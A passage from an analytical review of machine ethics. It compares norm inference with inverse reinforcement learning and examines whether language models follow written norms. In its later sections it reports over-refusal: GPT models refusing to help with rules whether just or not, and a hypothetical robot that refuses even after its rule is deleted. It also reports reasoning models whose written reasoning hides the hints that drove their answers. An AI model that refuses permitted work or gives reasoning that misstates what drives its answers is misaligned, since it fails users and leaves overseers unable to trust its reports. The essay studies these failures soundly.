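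In each of 500 trials, a planner that knew the norm gave 30 demonstrations of 30 steps each. Inverse reinforcement learning inferred a reward from them, and a robot then acted on that reward. In every trial, the robot did the wrong thing on 30% to 70% of steps. Kasenberg and colleagues conclude that no Markov reward can produce the right behaviour, because the current state does not include the patient's latest preference.

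This explanation is mistaken, because the robot's last action can serve as its memory. Suppose the robot obeys any signal it receives and otherwise repeats what it did in the previous step. Using only the current state, it will keep giving care after consent and keep withholding it after consent is withdrawn. A Markov reward of 1 for actions that fit this rule and 0 for all others would make the rule optimal.

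IRL probably failed for a different reason. The experiment used one feature for each of the six states, so the inferred reward could depend on the state but not on the action taken in it. The next state depends on the robot's action and on fresh random signals, but not on the current state. An action that leads to more reward from one state therefore does so from every state, and unless the two actions tie, the robot will always give care or never give it. Either policy would be wrong about half the time, with some chance variation, which fits the results. The argument about memory therefore relies on the three-state example. The consent experiment would support it if, say, the robot sometimes had to stop and recharge, because its last action would then no longer reveal what the patient wanted.

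### "Add it to the state"

Kasenberg and colleagues expect defenders of IRL to answer that designers can add the patient's current preference to the state. They reply that designers do not know in advance which facts about the past a norm will involve, and that knowing this is "virtually equivalent" to knowing the norm. Designers could store the robot's entire history instead, but then the robot would never be in the same state twice, and IRL would have nothing to generalise from. They accept that a system might be able to learn what to remember while it learns the reward, perhaps with recurrent neural networks, but point out that norm inference already learns what to remember.

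The first part of this reply is too strong. Storing the latest consent signal does not tell the robot whether consent calls for care or forbids it. But the designer must still guess that consent matters, and Scheutz's open-world argument gives reasons to expect that some such guesses will be wrong. Norm inference needs a similar guess, because someone must supply the propositions, such as "consent given", from which it builds its formulas. Kasenberg and colleagues acknowledge this and note that IRL usually needs ready-made features too.

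### Inferring a norm

Norm inference uses the same demonstrations as IRL, but to find a logical formula. In *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) turn each candidate formula into an automaton, a machine that reads the sequence of states and stores only the information needed to check the formula. They then calculate a violation cost, the smallest number of time steps one must delete for the rest to satisfy the formula. With discounting, the cost of deleting a set of steps N is the sum of γ^t over t in N, where γ is the discount factor. If the norm is "the room is always clean" and the room is dirty only at steps 1 and 2, the cost is γ + γ², or 1.97 when γ is 0.99.

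A low violation cost is not enough, because a formula that nothing could violate would have a cost of zero. The method therefore subtracts the violation cost of random behaviour from the demonstrator's, which favours formulas that the demonstrator satisfies and a random agent would break. It also prefers short formulas. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of 100 formulas, recombines and mutates them for 50 generations, and returns those that no other formula beats on both fit and length.

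Kasenberg and Scheutz tested norm inference on two small problems, 20 times each. In the first, a demonstrator keeps trying to reach a good state, although each attempt has only a 1% chance of success. The algorithm found the correct formula, "always good", in all 20 runs when it scored formulas by what the demonstrator did, but it usually settled on a formula that is always false when it scored them by what happened. Norm inference can therefore recover something like an intention, even when the demonstrator mostly fails to achieve it.

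The second problem involved a vacuum-cleaning robot whose norm was to keep vacuuming until the room was clean. The algorithm never recovered that formula. In every run it found "the room is always clean", which is shorter and produces the same behaviour in this environment. The two formulas could lead to different behaviour if the robot had another way to clean. Norm inference is therefore ambiguous, like IRL, because different norms can explain the same behaviour. Scoring by actions took about nine hours on average for a world of 77 states, and Kasenberg and Scheutz say that IRL could probably have handled both problems faster.

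In 2018, Kasenberg and colleagues also applied norm inference to a demonstrator that followed no norm. In each of 50 trials, they gave every cell of a 4 by 4 grid a random reward and had an agent demonstrate the best policy 30 times, for 30 steps each. The agent's moves did not go as intended 20% of the time. In many trials, a robot that followed the inferred norm earned nearly as much reward as the demonstrator. The test favoured the algorithm because each cell had its own proposition, so the inferred norm could refer directly to a rewarding cell.

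They present the comparison as a "normative wager" in which norm inference is the safer bet if you do not know what drives the demonstrator. The evidence for this claim is incomplete.

| Learner | Demonstrator maximises a reward | Demonstrator follows a norm |
|---|---|---|
| IRL | Assumed to work, without a test | Wrong on 30% to 70% of steps in the consent experiment |
| Norm inference | Close to the demonstrator's reward in many of 50 grid trials | Found one of two target formulas in 2017; no result for the consent norm |

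Kasenberg and colleagues never ran the two methods on the same task. They say norm inference could in principle find the consent norm, but the search would take a long time because the norm is complex. Norm inference from behaviour also fails to distinguish norms from habits. If everyone in a house drinks coffee after waking, the algorithm could infer the norm "always coffee after waking", though nobody demands it.

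### Norms as limits on a learner

Scheutz and his colleagues accept a role for learning. Arnold and colleagues agree that programmers cannot write all of morality by hand, and they propose a hybrid in which explicit norms constrain a reinforcement learner. The learner first finds the actions that best satisfy its norms and then maximises reward among those. In their example, a robot on a 3 by 3 grid can reach either of two goals. A norm forbids the nearer goal, so the robot learns to go to the other, even when the nearer one carries the higher reward.

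This applies the idea behind DIARC's check for impermissible actions to a machine that is still learning. The robot will not violate a norm for any reward, however large, if it has a way to comply. It also does not need to try a harmful action, such as stabbing someone, to learn that it should not do it. Its norms could come from spoken instructions or from grammatical inference, which builds an automaton from examples of acceptable and unacceptable sequences.

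Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2023) have since combined logic and learning in a different way. In *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning*, they use temporal-logic descriptions of a task to judge demonstrations and improve the rewards a robot infers from them. In simulated manipulation tasks, this greatly reduced the number of demonstrations the robot needed.

### Rewards with memory

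Later theory supports the claim that Markov rewards have limits. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that no Markov reward can express certain tasks, such as "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any direction will do. A reward can make going north best, but one that makes all four directions equally good also makes switching between them equally good. A convention of keeping to one side of a corridor, whichever side that is, has the same structure. The paper also shows that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without any single reward working in all of them, which is a problem for a robot in an open world.

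As *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) explains, these proofs concern rewards that are Markov on the same states that describe the environment. They therefore do not settle the dispute over adding facts to the state. Abel and colleagues set aside rewards based on history, partly because the number of possible histories grows so quickly with their length.

A reward machine is a small automaton that changes state when certain events occur and gives rewards according to its state, which avoids storing the whole history. For the consent norm, it would need one state for "the patient has consented" and another for "the patient has not". *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) presents a way to infer such a machine from an optimal agent's behaviour without seeing the rewards or the machine's states. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference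 From Raw State Trajectories*, also do without ready-made labels for the important events, and demonstrate their method on grid worlds.

Kasenberg and colleagues said this kind of mechanism might rescue IRL, so their objection about memory now applies only to the standard version. An inspector can also read a reward machine, at least while it is small. But *FORM* (2025) warns that learning one quickly becomes unfeasible as the numbers of states and events increase.

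### Agents that remember but cannot be inspected

Language models can take past events into account without anyone choosing in advance which ones matter. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this lets them learn unfamiliar norms. A model controls a newcomer in a simulated place such as a café, where the other agents follow an arbitrary hidden norm, such as visiting a certain zone before sitting down. A red X marks anyone who breaks the norm. After 200 steps, the model carries its written guess about the norm into new episodes.

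The best model, Claude Opus 5, completed its task without a violation in 55.3% of episodes. Memory does not seem to have been the main obstacle, since Opus 5 succeeded in 48.5% of episodes with norms about an agent's own timing, movement or history, but in only 30.3% with norms about sharing seats and other resources. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 44.0% to 90.7% when the researchers told it the norm, so inferring a norm was much harder than following one. The models learned mainly from their own penalties. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol kept a false belief although it had seen other agents act against that belief 173 times without penalty.

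Recent agents have also confused norms with habits. In *Reading the Room* (2026), Wynn, Satija and colleagues placed a newcomer among agents that shared their answers only with those who followed a hidden rule of style. Remembering the last ten debates was not enough for the newcomer to learn the rule. Adding a component that looked for norms helped, but the newcomer then copied other agents' harmless quirks along with the rule. In a similar check by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol never mistook an unpunished habit for the norm, although they tested it only on eight norms it had already mastered. The feedback may explain part of the difference, because a red X marked each violation in Li and colleagues' check, whereas Wynn and colleagues' newcomer received only the reply "No response."

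Some of Wynn and colleagues' components wrote down the rule they had inferred, which made the mistake easy to see. In one case the real norm required a single symbol, but the written rule also required a second symbol and the words "side" and "velmish". An inspector could delete the extra requirements. If the newcomer had learned the habits without writing down a rule, the inspector would have had to guess the rule from its odd replies.

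However, one cannot tell from a written rule how a language model will apply it. Even when GPT-5.6 Sol had the true norm, it broke the norm or failed its task in 9.3% of Li and colleagues' episodes. A conventional planning program with the same norm made no mistakes.

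## Language models and written norms

A language model given a description of the elder-care robot's dilemma can state both norms, explain what each is for and argue for a decision in ordinary English. Whether this makes it an explicit ethical agent in Scheutz's sense depends on whether the norms it states affect what it does.

Scheutz wants robots to reason with explicit norms, and his group wants people to be able to correct a robot by talking to it. Together, these points amount to three demands:

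1. The system contains the norm as a statement that people can read.
2. That statement drives the decision.
3. Changing the statement changes the behaviour in a predictable way.

A system can meet one of these demands and fail the others. Suppose a language model controls the elder-care robot, and its instructions include the rule about permission. If training has made the model likely to refuse requests for medicine, the robot may refuse the patient, quote the rule, and keep refusing after the supervisor deletes it. The supervisor could read the rule, but the rule did not cause the refusal. Or suppose the supervisor adds an exception for mild painkillers, and the robot starts to treat permission as optional for sleeping pills too. The written rule then affects the robot's behavior, but the supervisor cannot predict how.

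Kasenberg and Scheutz tested a planner on a simulated vacuum cleaner. In that small environment, the planner meets all three demands because it calculates each action from the written norms and their weights.

### Scheutz on language models

By 2024, companies were exploring whether language models could generate robots' action sequences. Scheutz, speaking to Tufts Now, saw the appeal. If a hospital robot finds the supply cupboard locked, it has to look for the key, and a model trained on text about locked doors may generate some suggestions. But when he asked ChatGPT about himself, its otherwise good summary of his work included a book he never wrote. He argues that a system built to produce likely patterns can never guarantee that its output is true.

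Scheutz wants robots to have fail-safes as well as built-in starting principles, and he thinks fail-safes matter even more when nobody knows exactly how a system learns. His lab's robots, for example, have built-in access control and accept new facts only from a trusted person. He also holds a patent, *Systems and methods for ensuring safe, norm-conforming and ethical behavior*, on testing a copy of a robot's control system in simulation and overriding the real robot if the copy fails. In *The “big red button” is too late*, Arnold and Scheutz rank this kind of testing below verification of a system's explicit ethical architecture.

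The invented book is a factual error, and likely patterns may be a better guide to norms than to facts. Norms depend on what a community expects, so being able to predict what most people would say helps a system identify them. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) compared models' predictions with people's collective judgements of everyday behaviour. GPT-4.5's predictions accounted for 89% of the variation in judgements of American norms and GPT-5's for 91%, more than nearly any individual person's did. However, the models' errors were systematic, so a thousand robots running the same model would tend to make the same mistakes.

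### Which mug?

A robot also has to apply the norms it has. *Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab et al., 2026), which Scheutz co-wrote, tested whether language models use norms to interpret ambiguous requests. For example, someone in a shared kitchen asks for a mug when one is clean and two have leftover coffee in them. Someone who wants a drink probably means the clean mug, but someone clearing up after an event probably means a dirty one.

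Abrams and colleagues wrote 120 scenes of this kind and asked 210 people online which object the speaker meant. Each participant read six scenes and could select more than one object. The researchers kept the 51 scenes in which the object they expected received the most votes or tied for the most. They then generated 9,000 variants of these scenes by changing details such as the setting and the type of object, 1,000 for each of seven norms and two conflicts between norms.

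Three of the norms require the helper to serve with clean items, cook with clean tools, and clean what is dirty. Two others forbid it to serve with decorative items or to clean things that somebody is using. The last two give priority to hazards such as broken glass, one during cleaning and the other in general. In the conflicts, hazards come before dirty items, and dirty items on a library floor come before books.

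Twelve models then picked objects under three conditions. In the first, they received only a plain description of the scene. The second added a formal version of the description in Prolog, a logic programming language, and the third also added a list of the norms. The table gives the percentage of expected answers.

| Model | Plain description | With formal version | With formal version and norms |
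|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3 2B | 27.5 | 46.7 | 60.7 |
| Granite-3 8B | 47.8 | 46.1 | 70.0 |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 40.6 | 37.6 | 70.9 |
| Phi-3 14B | 53.6 | 51.5 | 77.1 |
| Phi-4 3.8B | 54.0 | 38.7 | 54.4 |
| Llama-3 3B | 33.7 | 12.0 | 26.6 |
| Llama-3 8B | 41.5 | 46.6 | 75.5 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 43.4 | 45.2 | 69.9 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 54.1 | 43.4 | 67.7 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 44.8 | 45.1 | 80.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.6 | 51.4 | 93.6 |
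| GPT-4.1 | 57.0 | 59.6 | 99.6 |
| Average | 45.0 | 43.6 | 70.5 |

The formal version made little difference on average, although it helped Granite-3 2B a good deal and hurt Llama-3 3B even more. Listing the norms made a large difference. Abrams and colleagues conclude that the models have no strong knowledge of implicit norms but can follow norms they are given.

The results support the claim about stated norms much better than the claim about missing knowledge, because people did not agree on the answers either. Across the 51 scenes, only half of the 460 human answers included the expected object alone, while 34% included it with others and 16% left it out. The share that included it alone ranged from 31% to 65% depending on the norm. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, participants scored between −0.11 and 0.22. These figures overstate support for the expected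 answers, because the researchers had already dropped the 69 scenes in which another object won.

With no norms listed, eleven of the models scored between 39% and 69% on the 51 original scenes. A model that scores 57% may be interpreting an ambiguous scene much as people do, but an exact comparison is impossible because people could select several objects. The list of norms may have helped partly by indicating which of several reasonable interpretations the researchers intended.

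The 9,000 variants add less evidence than one might expect from their number, because nobody checked them with people and the 2,000 cases about decorative items and items in use come from only four scenes. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and most are small enough to run on a single graphics card. Newer models seem to have no published scores.

Abrams and colleagues did not run a symbolic system on the test. *Robots That Perform Norm-Based Reference Resolution*, by Abrams, Thierauf and Scheutz, describes a proof of concept in which a robot architecture handles such requests by reasoning with norms. A program given the nine rules and the formal descriptions should score almost perfectly on the 9,000 cases, because the same rules determined the right answers. Such a score would be little evidence of how well the program would work in a real kitchen.

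GPT-4.1's jump to 99.6% shows that a written norm can greatly change what a model does. It leaves open whether the model would follow a changed norm, because nobody told the models to serve drinks in dirty mugs. Li and colleagues' experiment with arbitrary norms comes closer to showing that a model would, since GPT-5.6 Sol could not have relied on custom and still usually succeeded once it was given the norm.

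### Results that favour the models

In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar describes more recent work in which language models do better. Lazar's group generated 1,000 short written cases and asked models to pick out the morally relevant features. The models still picked out largely the same features when the researchers added irrelevant detail, distracting tangents or a surrounding chat transcript. In another study, models wrote marking criteria for moral reasoning that matched those of human experts by as much as 89%. Lazar concludes that competence in reasoning about a single written case is "either solved or solvable".

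A written case leaves out the hardest part of a robot's task, as Lazar acknowledges. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluated language models' ethical competence. Almost all gave the model a case whose morally relevant features somebody had already picked out, which the survey compares to doing 99% of the work for it. Only one paper made the model find those features in a raw stream of information. Lazar's group has since labelled 190 first-person video clips to test this ability, but the group has no human baseline and makes no definitive claims about the results. So it is not yet clear that language models have solved the problem of connecting perception to norms, which also limits symbolic systems.

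### Refusing a command and giving a reason

Scheutz and Malle also expect a morally competent robot to justify itself. Wen, Ferraro and Matuszek (2024), in *GPT-4 as a Moral Reasoner for Robot Command Rejection*, compared GPT-4's reasons for refusing commands with people's. They described eight scenes in which somebody asks a robot to break a norm, for example by ordering carrot cake for a friend who hates it. GPT-4 ranked five prewritten replies. One agreed to the request, one refused without a reason, and the others refused with a reason based on the robot's role, the context or both.

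GPT-4 ranked a refusal first in all eight scenes. Of 100 people, who each read one scene, 81 agreed that the robot should refuse, but 64 thought the most important reason was of a different kind from GPT-4's. In the restaurant scene, GPT-4 preferred the reply that a good friend would not order carrot cake for a friend who hates it, while people mostly just mentioned that Robin hates it. Even so, 80 of the 100 rated GPT-4's preferred reply as appropriate, and their ratings did not seem to depend on whether they shared its reason.

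The disagreement is less damaging than it looks because people were divided too. Forty-four thought role and context equally important, 33 chose context and 23 chose role. Two participants picked at random would agree about 36% of the time, which is how often GPT-4 agreed with them, though people may agree more about any one scene. The high ratings are more worrying, because if people accept a refusal regardless of the reason, they are unlikely to notice when the robot's stated reason had nothing to do with its decision.

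The study cannot show why GPT-4 refused, since the researchers wrote the sentences it chose from. Every command was also improper, so a model that refused everything would have done just as well. Lazar's group tested for indiscriminate refusal by asking models to help people get around rules, many of them unjust, illegitimate or absurd. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate whether or not the rule deserved to be obeyed. Claude and Google's Gemini were better at distinguishing between the cases.

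### Training on written principles

Lazar and Scheutz start from similar premises about unforeseen situations but reach different conclusions. Lazar argues that an AI agent will need its own judgement because nobody can write down and enforce rules for every situation it will meet. Lazar mostly considered machine ethics a waste of time as a technical field until about 2022, and still calls it ludicrous to translate Kant's categorical imperative into a programming language. Some AI companies now combine written norms with learned judgement by stating their principles in ordinary language and training models on them.

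Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* describes in detail the values and behaviour that the company intends for its Claude models. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports a shift from rigid rules to reasoning from principles, with hard constraints such as a ban on helping with bioweapons. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Claude itself uses the constitution to produce training material, including conversations where the constitution might apply, responses that fit its values, and rankings of possible responses. Anthropic can then train later versions of Claude on this material.

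Anyone can read the constitution, so it meets the demand for a written statement, but its connection to any particular decision is indirect. Training adjusts the model's numerical parameters. DIARC looks up its set of impermissible actions before it acts, but nothing in training makes the model look up the relevant passage of the constitution. Editing the constitution has no effect on a model until someone retrains the model, and even then the result is uncertain. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may not always reflect the constitution's ideals.

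*Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trains a model to reason about the company's written safety policies before it answers. The researchers first give the model the policies along with each request, and a second model, which can also read the policies, selects the best examples. They then remove the policies from the requests and train the model to produce the same kind of reasoning without them. In further training, the second model rewards answers that comply with the policies.

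A model trained in this way can cite a policy that is not in the conversation. This looks much more like explicit ethical reasoning than a trained habit of refusal does, because the norm appears in words before the answer. But the model relies on what it learned about the policy in training, which may be incomplete or out of date. As with the constitution, changing the policy does not change the model until it is retrained.

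OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company's models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it a "formal framework", although it is written in prose, not logic. OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October 2026. The company's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not explicitly address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the revised spec's five core values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

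The revised Spec includes a chain of command, which determines whose instructions apply when they conflict. It has much the same purpose as the access control in Scheutz's lab, but OpenAI trains its models to respect it, whereas Scheutz's group builds access control into the robot. The Spec also has a new default of following relevant social norms, but this default does not state the norms, so the model still has to supply the norm about clean mugs itself. For everyday norms of this kind, the Spec does not meet even the demand that norms be written down.

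Models' behaviour is also hard to predict from the text of OpenAI's Model Spec. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once, so they do not show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not fully reflect the revised Spec and says it is exploring new training methods, according to a Reuters report relayed in 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026).

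Training on a written principle can also affect behaviour that the principle was not meant to cover. Lazar suspects that training models to obey the rules that apply to them has made them too eager to enforce other people's rules on users, and that this explains the GPT models' refusals. If so, the models are failing in the same way as the elder-care robot that learns an exception for painkillers and applies it to sleeping pills.

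### Whether the stated reasoning drives the answer

When a model writes out its reasoning, a supervisor can see which norm it mentions. This helps only if that reasoning produces the answer. Of the papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, 33 asked models to justify their moral verdicts, but none tested whether the justification was the real basis of the verdict. Only 13 tested whether researchers could steer a model's moral outlook while it was in use, for example through its instructions.

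Researchers have run such tests on other kinds of questions. Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut a model's written reasoning short or inserted a mistake and checked whether its answer changed. The answers depended heavily on the reasoning in some tasks and very little in others. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to multiple-choice questions. When the models changed their answers to follow a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time.

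These models are no longer current, and the questions were not about norms. But the care home robot could fail in a similar way. A patient's insistence might sway it while its written reasoning mentioned only the duty to relieve pain. Kasenberg and colleagues' explanation software avoids this problem because it works out its answers from the same norms that the planner uses.

A language model with a norm in its instructions meets part of Scheutz's standard. People can read the norm, and evidence from Abrams and colleagues and from Li and colleagues suggests that adding it usually changes behaviour in the intended direction. Nobody has shown that the model's stated reasoning about the norm produces its decisions. Researchers could use Lanham and colleagues' method to help test this, by replacing the norm partway through a model's reasoning and checking whether its action changes.

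Lazar proposes testing whether a model's judgements are consistent with each other, since a model can easily justify either side of a question. His group wrote 100 series of seven statements, each series ordered by desirability, and the models' judgements matched this order about 97% of the time. The group then had the models choose between these statements and unrelated ones. The models should choose the more desirable statements more often, but even the best models scored only 70% to 80% for consistency.

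The models were more consistent on subjects close to their alignment training. Lazar suspects that the character a model acquires in training may not carry over to unfamiliar subjects, but the group has not yet tested this. If so, a language model's values would be least reliable in the unforeseen situations where Scheutz wants explicit norms.
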